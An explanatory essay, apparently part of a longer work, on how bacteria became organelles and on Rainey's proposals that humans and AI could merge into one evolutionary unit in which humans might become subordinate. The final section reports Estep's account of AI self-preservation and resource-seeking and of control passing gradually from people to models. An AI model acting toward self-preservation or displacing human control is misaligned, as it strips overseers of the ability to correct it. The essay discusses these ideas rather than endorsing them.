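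A comparison like this cannot show whether vertical transmission or dependence came first. Vertical transmission may lead to dependence, but a host that already needs a bacterium also benefits from passing it on reliably. The two do not always occur together. Aphids pass a defensive bacterium called *Regiella* to their offspring with few failures, yet removing it does them no appreciable harm. The giant tubeworm *Riftia*, which lives on the deep-sea floor, cannot survive without the bacteria that feed it, but each generation must acquire them from the surrounding water.

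## How often such mergers happen, from chloroplasts to recent cases

Very few endosymbionts have become organelles. Most of the bacteria in Fisher and colleagues' collection are still recognisably bacteria, even when their hosts do badly without them. The mitochondrion is a more useful guide to other encounters if cells that live together for a long time regularly merge than if its origin was a fluke, so the cases where cells stayed separate need counting as well as the mergers.

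Karnkowska, García-Cunchillos and Sałek (2026), in *Living together*, count four events in which a cell gained a new function by turning a prokaryote into an organelle. They produced the mitochondrion, the chloroplast, the chromatophore of an amoeba and the nitroplast of a marine alga. The total depends on how biologists distinguish an organelle from an endosymbiont. Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues (2024), in *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles*, explain that most use protein import as the criterion, so that an endosymbiont becomes an organelle when the host's proteins enter it and perform essential functions that its own genes no longer provide.

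### Chloroplasts and how they spread

The chloroplast began when a single-celled eukaryote that already had mitochondria took in a cyanobacterium and kept it. The host could probably swallow other cells, so capture explains the chloroplast much more easily than the mitochondrion.

Biologists disagree about which cyanobacterium became the chloroplast. *An Expanded Ribosomal Phylogeny of Cyanobacteria Supports a Deep Placement of Plastids* (Moore, Magnabosco and colleagues, 2019) describes two positions. In one, chloroplasts branched off fairly late and are closest to cyanobacteria that fix nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas into ammonia that cells can use. In the other, which the paper's own tree supports, chloroplasts branched off early, and their closest known relative would be *Gloeomargarita lithophora*, a freshwater species. The answer affects what the host may have gained first, because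 a nitrogen-fixing partner could have supplied ammonia as well as sugar.

The merger produced three living lineages: the red algae, the green algae together with the land plants, and a small group called the glaucophytes. Glaucophyte chloroplasts still have a layer of peptidoglycan, the material of bacterial cell walls.

*Dating the Origin and Spread of Plastids and Chromatophores* (Pietluch, Mackiewicz and colleagues, 2025) estimates when chloroplasts originated by comparing 30 proteins they still encode across 108 cyanobacteria, algae and plants. The study used six versions of the molecular clock, each with three sets of fossil dates. With the newest fossils, the ancestor of chloroplasts separated from the *Gloeomargarita* line 2.2 to 2.0 billion years ago, and the glaucophytes separated from the other algae 2.1 to 1.8 billion years ago. The merger should lie between these two splits. The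 choice of clock mattered more than the choice of fossils, since the two most different clocks disagreed by as much as 282 million years on average, while changing the fossils moved the dates by at most 135 million.

These dates fit poorly with Kay and colleagues' estimate that the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes lived 1.80 to 1.67 billion years ago. Algae are a branch within the eukaryotes, so their chloroplasts cannot be older than that ancestor. Either Kay and colleagues' date is too young or most of Pietluch and colleagues' range is too old. *A molecular timescale for eukaryote evolution* describes fossil filaments from central India, about 1.6 billion years old, that some researchers interpret as red algae. If they are right, algae already had chloroplasts by then, but the oldest widely accepted red alga is several hundred million years younger.

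Chloroplasts later spread through mergers between eukaryotes. Pietluch and colleagues estimate that the ancestors of the cryptophytes, a group of single-celled algae, engulfed a red alga 1.7 to 1.4 billion years ago. They estimate that an amoeba that gave rise to another group, the chlorarachniophytes, engulfed a green alga 1.1 to 1.0 billion years ago. In both groups, a shrunken remnant of the engulfed alga's nucleus still lies beside the chloroplast. The ancestors of *Euglena* and its relatives separately engulfed a green alga. Chloroplasts from red algae also reached diatoms and dinoflagellates, two major groups of plankton, probably through further rounds in which one alga engulfed another. Biologists still dispute whether the red-algal chloroplasts trace back to one engulfed alga or two.

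*Karenia* and its relatives, a family of dinoflagellate algae, replaced their original chloroplasts with ones from another group of algae, the haptophytes. *New plastids, old proteins* reports that the new chloroplasts run partly on proteins left over from the old ones. Nitrogen processing, for example, uses an enzyme inherited from the old chloroplast, then one that came with the new chloroplast.

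### The chromatophore and the nitroplast

Most species in the amoeba genus *Paulinella* eat bacteria, but a few live by photosynthesis. Each photosynthetic cell contains two blue-green bodies called chromatophores, descended from a cyanobacterium only distantly related to the ancestor of chloroplasts. A chromatophore has about 140 times the volume of its free-living relatives and has lost about two-thirds of its genes. It keeps about 870 protein-coding genes, several times more than a chloroplast. Chromatophores divide in step with the amoeba, and each daughter cell receives one.

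Sørensen and colleagues review the evidence that host proteins enter the chromatophore. In one experiment, researchers gave the amoebae radioactive amino acids while blocking either the host's ribosomes or the chromatophore's. The host's ribosomes made two small proteins of the light-capturing machinery, which then joined parts made inside the chromatophore. Later work on purified chromatophores identified hundreds of imported proteins. Most came from the amoeba's own genes, though some came from the original endosymbiont or other bacteria. The imported proteins appear to travel through the Golgi apparatus, where eukaryotic cells sort and package proteins, so *Paulinella* evolved a different route from the one chloroplasts and mitochondria use.

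The chromatophore's age is uncertain. Delaye, Valadez-Cano and Pérez-Zamorano (2016), in *How Really Ancient Is Paulinella Chromatophora?*, estimated that the photosynthetic species split from their bacteria-eating relatives 90 to 140 million years ago, which would be the chromatophore's maximum age. Pietluch and colleagues used six clocks, four of which put the merger before 292 to 266 million years ago, while the other two put it at 118 and 67 million years ago. On every estimate, the chromatophore is much younger than the chloroplast.

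The nitroplast is the first known organelle that fixes nitrogen. Its host, *Braarudosphaera bigelowii*, is a single-celled marine alga that already had mitochondria and chloroplasts. The endosymbiont, UCYN-A, is a cyanobacterium that has lost the genes for photosynthesis but kept those for fixing nitrogen. It supplies nitrogen to the alga in return for carbon compounds, and the two have evolved together for about 91 million years. Coale, Loconte and colleagues (2024), in *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga*, reported that UCYN-A divides in coordination with the alga's other organelles and imports proteins encoded in the alga's genome. They concluded that it is now an organelle, at an early stage of its evolution.

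An analysis of the proteins in purified UCYN-A found more than 350 from the host. About 62 per cent carry what appears to be an address tag, at the end of the protein instead of the front. Researchers have found no genes that moved from UCYN-A to the alga's nucleus. The host seems to have replaced UCYN-A's missing proteins with its own, so an endosymbiont can become an organelle without much gene transfer.

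*B. bigelowii* can still lose UCYN-A in culture and survive if researchers supply other nitrogen compounds, but the organelle has never grown outside the alga. Researchers have examined one strain of UCYN-A closely, and *Metagenomics reveals the genetic diversity between sublineages of UCYN-A* argues that two others are probably nitroplasts too, because they lack the same genes and would need the same imported proteins.

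### Partnerships close to the line

Several other endosymbionts receive a few proteins from their hosts. The table lists them with the organelles, mostly using figures from Sørensen and colleagues' review.

| Endosymbiont or organelle | Host | Age (million years) | Genome (million DNA letters) | Host proteins found inside or closely attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloroplast | Algae and plants | More than 1,500 | About 0.15 | Nearly all of about 3,000 kinds |
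| Chromatophore | *Paulinella* | 67 to more than 290 | About 1 | Hundreds |
| Nitroplast | *B. bigelowii* | About 91 | About 1.4 | More than 350 |
| Spheroid body | *Epithemia*, a diatom | 12–35 | 2.5–3.0 | 6 |
| *Kinetoplastibacterium* | *Angomonas*, an insect gut microbe | 40–120 | 0.8 | 7 by 2024, more since |
| *Buchnera* | Pea aphid | More than 100 | 0.64 | 1 |
| *Nardonella* | Red palm weevil | More than 100 | 0.20–0.23 | 2 |
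| *Sodalis* | Cereal weevil | 20 | 4.5 | 1 |

An endosymbiont can have a very small genome without being an organelle. *Nardonella* has about a sixth as much DNA as the nitroplast but far fewer known imported proteins. It now does almost nothing for the weevil except make tyrosine, which the insect needs for its hard outer layer. It lacks the gene for the last step in making tyrosine, which a weevil enzyme carries out. Low counts of imported proteins may also reflect incomplete searches. The study of *Epithemia* detected only 6.5 per cent of the proteins predicted from the diatom's nuclear genome, although studies that examined the chromatophore and nitroplast in similar depth found many more imports.

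Even a few imported proteins can give the host considerable control. Each *Angomonas* cell has a single endosymbiont, which divides just before its host. Three of the seven imported proteins gather where the bacterium divides, and two of these resemble proteins that divide mitochondria or chloroplasts. *Subcellular proteomics reveals a blueprint for endosymbiont integration in trypanosomatid Angomonas deanei*, published in 2026, reports several more host proteins that reach the bacterium.

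Cicadas depend on a bacterium called *Hodgkinia*. In a 2026 preprint, *A mitochondrion-like ribosome in an insect endosymbiont*, Fernández, Warren and colleagues found that *Hodgkinia*'s ribosomes have lost bacterial proteins and taken up proteins from the insect. Mitochondrial ribosomes independently went through a similar change in their own hosts. The team infers that many oddities of mitochondrial ribosomes came from long life inside a host rather than from anything unique to mitochondria.

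Another endosymbiont, *Azoamicus ciliaticola*, lives inside ciliates (single-celled swimmers covered in tiny hairs) in water without oxygen. Like a mitochondrion, it respires and makes ATP, but it uses nitrate instead of oxygen. Researchers counted up to about 24,500 of its host cells per litre in Lake Zug in Switzerland, and related bacteria occur in lakes and wastewater around the world.

### Partners that hosts digested, borrowed or replaced

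Digestion is by far the most common outcome for a bacterium that enters a predatory cell. A predator that ate five bacteria an hour would digest more than 40,000 in a year, and single-celled predators have been eating for well over a billion years. Most bacteria that avoid digestion do not become useful to the host. Karnkowska and colleagues note that endosymbionts that provide a well-defined benefit, such as fixing carbon or nitrogen, are fairly uncommon in single-celled eukaryotes, and that many others persist with little or no apparent benefit to the host.

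Some predators digest most of an alga but keep its chloroplasts working for a while, so the chloroplasts can feed the host without becoming part of its lineage. Biologists call this kleptoplasty, and it occurs in dinoflagellates, relatives of *Euglena* and several other groups. The host must keep catching algae because chloroplasts need a steady supply of proteins encoded in the alga's nucleus. One ciliate, *Mesodinium rubrum*, extends the life of its captured chloroplasts by keeping the algal nucleus as well, though it must eventually replace the nucleus too.

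Even endosymbionts that hosts have passed on for millions of years can disappear. As an insect's endosymbionts lose genes, the insect may compensate with its own proteins or with genes acquired from other bacteria, which lets the endosymbionts lose still more. In 2015, the biologists Gordon Bennett and Nancy Moran called this an "evolutionary rabbit hole". The insect comes to depend on a partner that is working less and less well, and if the partner fails, both may die out.

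Sometimes the host escapes by finding another partner. The ancestors of cereal weevils replaced *Nardonella* with *Sodalis* about 20 million years ago, although *Nardonella* had lived in weevils for more than 100 million years. Cereal weevils restrain *Sodalis* with a small protein called ColA, which enters the bacterium and affects its growth. Antibodies against ColA also bind to *Nardonella* from palm weevils, which suggests that weevils used ColA on their old partner before using it on the new one.

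*Hodgkinia* is deeply integrated with its hosts and has a mitochondrion-like ribosome, but some insects have replaced it too. In 2018, Yu Matsuura and colleagues reported that several Japanese cicada species had lost it and depended instead on fungi descended from parasites that kill cicadas. Ciliates of the genus *Euplotes* apparently cannot live without some endosymbiont, but they replace their bacteria so often that Karnkowska and colleagues describe the associations as mainly horizontal.

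### Mergers in the laboratory

The best-known laboratory case began by accident in 1966, when the biologist Kwang Jeon found that bacteria had infected a strain of large amoebae, with up to about 150,000 in each cell. Many amoebae died, and the rest grew poorly. Jeon kept the survivors, and within a few years they were growing much better, with about 42,000 bacteria each.

He then transplanted nuclei between cells to test whether the amoebae had come to need the bacteria. When he put a nucleus from an infected amoeba into the body of an uninfected one, the cell survived only if live bacteria were also present. Later work found that the infected amoebae had stopped using their own gene for an essential enzyme and apparently relied on the bacteria's version. The amoebae had become dependent within years, without gaining any obvious advantage over their uninfected relatives, but the bacteria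 did not become organelles.

Giger, Ernst and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi*, deliberately started a partnership between a bacterium and a fungus. Some strains of the fungus *Rhizopus microsporus* naturally contain the bacterium *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica* and cannot form spores without it. Other strains contain no bacteria and resist infection. The team softened the wall of a fungus with enzymes, pierced it with a hollow needle whose opening was less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and injected up to about 30 bacteria under pressure.

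The researchers first tried *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. It multiplied quickly and formed clumps, and the fungus built walls across its threads to seal the clumps off. Some of the sealed compartments burst. The rest of the fungus grew normally, and none of its spores contained *E. coli*, even though the test could detect one such spore in a million.

*M. rhizoxinica* did better in a fungal strain that does not normally host it. The bacteria spread through the fungus, which did not wall them off, and some reached the spores. At first only about one spore in 10,000 contained bacteria, and just 6.3 per cent of those germinated, compared with 63 per cent of spores without bacteria. The team used a machine to pick out the infected spores, grew them and repeated the process ten times. After that, 75 per cent of infected spores germinated, and in the best line 24 per cent of all spores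 carried bacteria.

To find out which partner had adapted, the researchers put original bacteria into the evolved fungus and evolved bacteria into the original fungus. The evolved fungus did as well with original bacteria as with evolved ones. The researchers found mutations in the fungus's DNA but none in the bacteria's. The evolved spores also contained fewer bacteria, which probably helped the spores germinate.

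The partnership still depended on the sorting machine. Without it, infected spores in the original pairing fell below one in 100,000 after a single round of growth, and the evolved pairing lasted only four or five rounds. The bacterium did make rhizoxin, a toxin that protects its natural hosts from predators, but the experiment had no predators, so the toxin was no help. Infected spores also aged badly, and fewer than 5 per cent germinated after about a month in storage.

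Gassler, Giger and colleagues (2025), in *Induced endosymbiosis between a fungus and bacterium*, repeated the approach with *Ralstonia pickettii*, which normally lives freely in soil and water. The bacteria doubled every 1.7 hours inside the fungus and triggered defence genes. Only 3 to 11 per cent of infected spores germinated at first, compared with about 52 per cent in the uninfected strain. The team selected infected spores for up to 20 rounds. Germination improved and the defence genes became less active, which they interpret as a shift from antagonism to commensalism, where one partner benefits and the other is unharmed. That term understates the harm to the infected fungus, which grew more slowly after selection. After 28 days in storage without food, only 1 of 288 infected spores from the last round germinated, compared with 93 of 288 uninfected ones.

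These experiments show that a host can start passing on a new bacterium within one generation and adapt to it within ten or twenty, if something keeps removing the offspring that lack it. Giger and colleagues cite earlier attempts to install engineered *E. coli* or cyanobacteria in yeast, none of which produced a stable endosymbiosis. There have been few attempts, and the researchers chose bacteria that seemed likely to survive, so the results cannot establish how often such mergers succeed in nature.

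### The cells that stayed free

Nearly all bacteria and archaea descend from cells that never merged with anything. The archaeal relatives of the first host still live in ocean sediments. Free-living alphaproteobacteria, from the same broad group as the mitochondrion, are among the most abundant cells in the sea. *Prochlorococcus*, a close relative of the chromatophore, is the most numerous photosynthetic organism on Earth, while chromatophores live in only a few species of the amoeba *Paulinella*.

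Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) estimated in *The biomass distribution on Earth* that bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon and archaea about 7 billion, compared with about 2 billion for all animals. The estimate for bacteria could be wrong by a factor of ten, mainly because many live deep underground, but even a tenth of it would exceed the estimate for animals.

Animals, however, are a poor measure of how well merged cells have done. Plants contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon. With fungi, animals and single-celled eukaryotes, the total is about 468 billion, roughly six times as much as in bacteria and archaea combined. Much of the plant figure is wood, which is mostly dead cells. Merged cells make up most of life by weight, but they did not displace the cells that stayed free, which still vastly outnumber them.

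### How often do cells merge?

Turning the four mergers into a rate requires a count of the opportunities for a merger, and there is no agreed count. One candidate is the number of microbial lineages, since each might have become an organelle. In 2016, Kenneth Locey and Jay Lennon estimated that there are up to a trillion microbial species by extrapolating from a mathematical relationship between the number of individuals and the number of species. In 2019, Stilianos Louca and colleagues estimated that there are only 0.8 to 1.6 million kinds of bacteria and archaea, based on differences in one gene. These estimates give a rate between about four mergers per trillion lineages and four per million.

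Another possible denominator is the number of lasting associations in which one organism lives inside another's cells. Nobody has counted these. They should be counted by independent origin, because nearly all of the roughly 5,000 aphid species, for example, inherited *Buchnera* from one ancestor. Fisher and colleagues' collection included 58 kinds of bacteria, although some lived outside cells. A hundred origins would therefore be a low guess, and 10,000 might not be a high one. Four mergers would be 4 per cent of the first total and 0.04 per cent of the second.

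The narrowest denominator includes only organelle-like cases, meaning endosymbionts that receive proteins from their hosts. Sørensen and colleagues discuss seven besides the accepted organelles: the five in the table, a pair of bacteria that live one inside the other in mealybugs, and the nitrogen-fixing bacteria in the roots of peas and beans. *Hodgkinia* makes eight, so the accepted organelles are 4 of 12, or a third.

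| Denominator | Assumed number | Share that became organelles |
|---|---|---|
| Microbial lineages, high estimate | 1 trillion | 4 in a trillion |
| Microbial lineages, low estimate | 1 million | 4 in a million |
| Lasting intracellular associations, high guess | 10,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Lasting intracellular associations, low guess | 100 | 1 in 25 |
| Endosymbionts that receive host proteins | 12 | 1 in 3 |

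The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about 80 billion because they measure different probabilities. Dividing by lineages gives the chance that a microbe picked at random has a relative that became an organelle's ancestor. Dividing by organelle-like cases gives the chance that a partnership already far along will complete the merger. An established population that has only just met a newcomer is closer to the microbe picked at random.

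The number of mergers also depends on what counts as one. Including mergers between two eukaryotes, in which one engulfed a red or green alga, adds at least three. Mergers are rare, but a few have had an enormous number of descendants. Karnkowska and colleagues estimate that the lineage founded by the first chloroplast contains 450,000 to 500,000 species, while the *Paulinella* chromatophore has not led to a comparable burst of new species.

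### What observers were bound to find

Another problem with using the mitochondrion to estimate how often mergers happen is that humans are made of eukaryotic cells, so human biologists were certain to find at least one merger in their own ancestry, however improbable such mergers are. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter made this kind of argument about the steps of evolution.

Suppose simple cells produce a eukaryote-like merger either on 90 per cent of the planets where they arise or on one in a million. If only merged cells can give rise to observers, every observer will find a merger in their own planet's history, whichever hypothesis is true, so finding one gives no reason to prefer either.

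There are two ways to resist this conclusion. One is to deny that observers need merged cells. If large prokaryotes could also have evolved into observers, the fact that humans came from a merger would be some evidence that mergers are a common route. Lynch and Marinov's energy calculations leave this possibility open, but no known prokaryote has produced anything close to an animal. The other is to accept the self-indication assumption, that a person's own existence favours hypotheses under which more observers exist. This would favour the 90 per cent hypothesis, but the assumption is controversial because it also favours any theory that predicts more people, however weak the other evidence for that theory.

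Selection explains why observers find at least one merger between an archaeon and a bacterium, but not why they find only one. If such mergers were easy, we might expect several lineages to have arisen separately, but every known eukaryote traces back to the same event. This suggests that the merger was difficult, but the evidence is weak because early members of the surviving lineage may have eaten or outcompeted any later lineages, and earlier ones may have died out without leaving a trace.

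The later mergers are less affected by observer selection. Animals depend heavily on plants for food, so the chloroplast may also have been necessary for human observers, but people would almost certainly exist without the chromatophore or the nitroplast. These two cases are therefore fair evidence that cells can turn bacteria into organelles more than once. However, their hosts were eukaryotes that could already swallow other cells and move proteins around inside themselves, so these cases provide little evidence of how often two simple cells merge, which still has only one known example.

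The two recent cases may also mean that most organelles do not last. If both arose in the past 140 million years, the same pace over 1.5 billion years would have produced about 21 organelles. If the chromatophore is closer to 290 million years old, the figure is about 10. Only the chloroplast is known from the earlier part of that period. Most lineages with new organelles may have died out, the recent pace may be unusual, or biologists may have missed some old cases. Two events are too few to choose between these explanations.

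Some cases have almost certainly escaped notice. Researchers had regarded UCYN-A as an ordinary endosymbiont for more than a decade before anyone showed that it imports proteins. Karnkowska and colleagues point out that most known endosymbioses in single-celled eukaryotes were found in laboratory cultures, where some hosts lose their endosymbionts. They add that for many groups nobody knows how common endosymbionts are in the wild.

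## The claim that humans could become components of an AI system

Paul Rainey, who directs a department at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Germany, argues that people could set up the conditions for a transition in individuality through laws, customs or business practices, and might do so without intending to. He thinks humans and AI would not have to wait for the kind of accident that has very seldom turned one cell into another's organelle. If they did, that rarity would count heavily against the merger model. Rainey has made the case in three papers since 2023. In the earliest, humans carry AI much as cells carry mitochondria. In the latest, he warns that AI could instead carry humans.

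### How outside conditions can create a unit

Rainey starts from a puzzle about how new evolutionary individuals arise. A loose cluster of cells does not reproduce as a cluster, so natural selection cannot yet favour one cluster over another. Selection among clusters therefore cannot explain how clusters first came to reproduce, because it requires that they already do.

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) avoids this circularity through ecological scaffolding, in which the environment temporarily supplies the missing properties and the cluster may later evolve its own versions of them. Rainey's example is a pond whose bacteria have used up most of the oxygen. Cells that reach the surface grow much better, but they can stay there only if they are anchored to a reed. A single cell settles on a reed and its descendants form a mat around it,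 which eventually becomes too heavy and sinks. A cell that drifts over from another mat then founds a new one on the empty reed.

The mats are separate because the reeds stand apart, and they reproduce because cells drift between reeds. Each mat resembles its parent because a single cell founds it. The cells did not evolve to produce any of this, but selection now acts on whole mats. Fast-growing cells may build a mat that soon sinks, while slower-growing cells that make more of the glue holding them together may build one that lasts long enough to seed others. In time the cells could evolve their own life cycle, alternating between cells that form the mat and cells that disperse. Laboratory experiments have produced cycles of this kind.

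Unrelated partners face a different problem, because each new unit has to inherit both of them in proportions that work. Rainey illustrates this with an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell. They took two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in whether they carried a gene for a red or a green fluorescent protein. They filled 60 wells of a plastic plate with equal mixtures of the two, which look yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and discarded the rest. They then moved about 100 cells from each chosen well into each of two fresh wells, bringing the total back to 60.

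In one version of the experiment, researchers chose the 30 wells closest to yellow, and in the other they chose wells at random. After 35 rounds, the randomly chosen communities were all green, because green cells grow faster. The communities chosen for their colour were still yellow.

The result is numerically plausible. Suppose faster growth raises the ratio of green to red cells by 15 per cent in each round. An evenly mixed well would then be about 53 per cent green after one round. The share of green cells in samples of 100 varies by chance by about five percentage points in either direction, so picking the yellowest wells can cancel the shift caused by faster growth. Without this selection, the advantage would compound, and after 35 rounds there would be about 133 green cells for every red one (1.15^35). Nearly half of all 100-cell samples would then contain no red cells.

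The experimenters imposed everything that made these communities behave as units. Rainey expects continued selection to make this outside help unnecessary. In his example, only one community in ten closely resembles its parent at first. Then a mutation makes some red cells interact more with green ones, and half of that community's offspring resemble it. Its line would leave five times as many good copies per round as the others and quickly replace them. A 2020 mathematical model by Guilhem Doulcier and colleagues supports this, since the simulated partners evolved ways of correcting their own proportions that persisted after the outside selection stopped.

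The evidence that a unit can survive once its scaffold is removed is mostly theoretical. Rainey reports that selection kept the communities yellow, but does not report that the two strains came to depend on each other. The fungus and bacterium that Giger and colleagues paired still needed the sorting machine after ten rounds of selection.

Rainey also lists ways red and green cells could secure their partnership. They might stick together, influence each other's growth through chemicals, or end up one inside the other. The green bacterium might also acquire the gene for the red protein, and then the well would stay yellow even if every red cell died. Selection for a joint product preserves both partners only while both are needed to make it.

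### Children who inherit their parents' devices

Before he turns to AI, Rainey considers whether people could become parts of a purely human unit, as bees are parts of a colony. He imagines a government that assigns everyone to a group, forbids migration and marriage between groups, and splits a group in two when it meets some target. Groups that split would replace groups that failed. Selection would then act on groups, but only while someone enforced the rules, because individuals would gain by breaking them. The groups could do without enforcement only if they evolved something like a queen bee, with one reproductive line and many sterile relatives. Rainey thinks this is almost impossible and would be horrific.

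Rainey thinks a partnership with AI is much more plausible. Phones and their software already influence people's health, travel, purchases and choice of partner, so they probably affect how many children people have. Devices that learn from their users also come to differ from one another. They don't reproduce, but he points out that copying their contents would be enough. If a law required everyone to have an AI device and to copy its contents to a device for each child, every child would inherit both the parents' genes and an AI system shaped by the parents' lives.

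A family's AI system might, for instance, be unusually good at getting its users to see a doctor early. If more of their children survived as a result and received copies of the same system, it would spread along with the family's genes, and selection would act on the human and the AI as a pair. The device depends on its human from the start because it cannot make or copy itself. The human does not depend on the device at first, but Rainey expects continued selection to change that quickly. He sees little difference in principle between this arrangement and the early stages of the eukaryotic cell.

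Inheritance from one parent limits competition among mitochondria, so Rainey suggests that copying from one parent would probably work best for devices too. His main worry is that groups outside the family, such as a government or a religious movement, could steer behaviour towards their own goals by altering the algorithms that parents pass on.

Rainey also addresses the objection that hammers are tools too, and people pass them on without merging with them. Hammers do affect human survival and their design evolves, but they can hardly learn from their users. An AI system can respond to a person immediately and provoke an immediate response in return, which Rainey thinks makes mutual dependence develop much faster.

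He calls such transitions "imminently realizable". That describes the rule, which a parliament could pass in a year, better than the evolution that is supposed to follow. The 35 rounds of the bacterial experiment took 70 days, whereas 35 human generations, at 27 years each, take about 950 years. If families with a certain kind of AI system had 5 per cent more surviving children than others, that system would need about 94 generations, or some 2,500 years, to spread from 1 per cent of families to half. Dependence could develop much sooner because people and software learn within a lifetime. But this learning does not require selection among pairs, the process that would make each pair a unit.

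### One system shared by everyone

*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025), an opinion piece in *PNAS*, describes a hypothetical AI system spread through the world's institutions rather than a family device. Michael Hochberg is an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier. The system has no clear boundary and does not copy itself, but it works as a single unit. It advises people, mediates between them and probably alters its own code in response to what happens. Nobody would have to plan it as a whole, because economic and other competition could favour whichever system is best at embedding itself in human networks and coordinating them.

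Rainey and Hochberg's main precedent is the eukaryotic cell. In their human version, AI becomes the informational centre, while humans supply reproduction, energy and bodies. These roles do not match the cell's very well. In the cell, the archaeon provided the body and controlled information, while the bacterium supplied energy. Humans would provide both the body and the energy, leaving AI with only the control of information. Whether humans or AI would be the host therefore depends on whether "host" means the partner that contains the other or the partner that governs.

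They add the caveat that the archaeon and the bacterium came from lineages that had been separate for a very long time, whereas AI arises from within the human lineage. An AI system has no wild ancestors that once lived without people.

A more basic difficulty is that their global system does not reproduce. If there is only one, it has no offspring that could differ in how well they do. They suggest that competition between cultures could turn into competition between combinations of culture and AI, which would at least give selection several things to act on. But cultures spread and absorb one another more readily than they leave distinct offspring.

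*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, a critique from October 2025, makes a related objection to applying this branch of evolutionary theory to human societies. It discusses the work of the ecologist Yohay Carmel, who judged societies by their size, their specialisation and how far their members can live apart from them. The critique accepts that people depend on one another more than ever but denies that this makes a society a unit that reproduces. The objection also applies to Rainey and Hochberg, who base their claim on growing interdependence between humans and AI. People already depend on the electricity grid, for example, but do not reproduce with it as a unit.

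### Three ways to make a composite

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, addresses the caveat about AI's origin and concedes a point about reproduction. He proposes a new category, autogenic transitions, for cases in which a lineage produces a component from within itself and then begins to inherit it as part of a larger individual.

He has no complete example of one, but he describes what usually happens to things that a lineage produces from within. Most remain part of the individual or population that made them. When a gene is duplicated, for example, both copies belong to the same organism, and a language survives only while people speak it. A few become independent, such as certain cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, whose cells now spread from animal to animal and evolve as separate lineages. These cancers still harm the species they came from.

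Experiments with microbes have also produced a middle outcome. Mutant cells that at first exploited a simple group of cells came to act as its reproductive cells, helping it to multiply. Rainey takes this as evidence that an internal lineage can be brought into a new whole, although the cells were close relatives rather than two different kinds of thing.

He then describes three routes by which humans and AI could form a composite:

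- **AI that persists without reproducing.** Developers retrain and update a system, so it keeps its improvements from one version to the next. Today's large language models broadly fit this description.
- **AI that copies itself.** Separate AI lineages vary, reproduce and compete, then enter partnerships with people as free-living microbes did with each other. Their interests may conflict with those of people, so the partnership would need some means of policing.
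- **AI that children inherit.** This is the device scenario from 2023. AI becomes part of how each generation is raised, and a stable rule passes the pair on together.

The global system of 2025 is of the persistent kind, which Rainey now concludes falls short of a transition. Such a system can change which people leave descendants, but it does not make the combination of humans and AI reproduce. It could come close if institutions let people have children only in association with a particular AI system. He regards the inherited kind as the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition and thinks it could lead to much the same outcome as the self-copying kind.

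Rainey's fourth setting is business, which he thinks is a likely place for the process to start. Companies vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily leave offspring that resemble them. If a company's routines, knowledge, training methods and decisions were held in a portable AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new site, hire new people and obtain a business much like the original. Markets would then favour the businesses that copied themselves most reliably. Rainey expects that these businesses would select, train and keep people according to how well they complied with the system.

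He thanks Thore Schönfeldt, a researcher at the University of Vienna, for the idea that businesses are suited to this. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt argues that it has been unclear how humans and self-copying AI could undergo this kind of selection, and proposes organisations as the unit of selection.

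The business example is easier to imagine than the device scenario because it needs no law about children and no intention to merge. But it gives people a weaker place, because a new business would recruit its staff from outside, as giant tubeworms acquire their bacteria from their surroundings. A cell, by contrast, inherits its mitochondria from its parent. The software would pass from one business to the next, and any suitable people could fill the jobs.

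Rainey ends by warning that humans could be, in his words, "as the mitochondria", essential but subordinate, even though AI came from them. In every known transition, the parts have lost much of their independence. In the eukaryotic cell, control went to the nucleus, which he traces to the archaeon. He argues that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees control to the lineage that started the process. Once selection acts on the whole, the origin of the parts does not matter.

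An evolutionary individual, such as a tree, need not have a mind. A person could in principle be part of a unit that evolves as a whole while still having a separate mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) addresses this gap in Rainey and Hochberg's proposal by asking what further organisation would make a human–AI composite a single thinker.

### Who would be the host?

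Joan Slonczewski, a microbiologist and science-fiction novelist, made the comparison before Rainey did, describing humans in 2013 as the future mitochondria of their own machines. In Rainey's 2023 device scenario, the human looks more like the host, because the device travels with the human lineage, depends on it from the start and passes down through one parent. By 2026 Rainey was warning that humans could take the role of the mitochondria, as Slonczewski had suggested.

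Sam Altman's 2017 essay *The Merge* uses the word more loosely, without describing a host or an organelle. Altman was then a technology investor and a co-founder of OpenAI, which he now runs. He wrote that the merge had already begun, because phones and social media were directing what people did and felt, and that it might continue through brain implants or close friendship with a chatbot. He thought humans might otherwise be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a larger one and then stops running. The essay describes the alternative to merging as a conflict between two species that both want to be dominant.

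Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, places human–AI partnership within a general theory of evolution that gives a central role to symbiogenesis, the origin of new organisms through merger. In computer experiments, he and his colleagues repeatedly joined pairs of short random programs, ran each pair as one program and split it again. Programs that copied themselves eventually appeared. He sees people and their technology as already parts of a larger whole, with AI as a recent addition, so he too does not cast one partner permanently as the organelle. The experiments support the idea that joining things together can produce new replicators, but they provide no evidence about which partner would end up in control.

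*Instrumental succession* (2026), by Preston Estep of the Mind First Foundation in the United States, makes the most explicit case for pursuing merger. Estep begins with the familiar AI risk argument that almost any AI system with a fixed goal will try to preserve itself, gain resources and improve its abilities, because these help with nearly every goal. He objects that today's leading models have no fixed goal of their own and serve the passing goals of millions of users. But the companies that run the models already do these things on their behalf, by protecting them from attack and copying, buying computing power for them and improving them.

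He expects the companies to hand this work over to the models gradually. As evidence, he cites Anthropic's figure that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. He compares the process to a car with controls for both a driver and a computer. The computer learns from the driver and takes over more of the driving, until the driver's controls no longer do anything.

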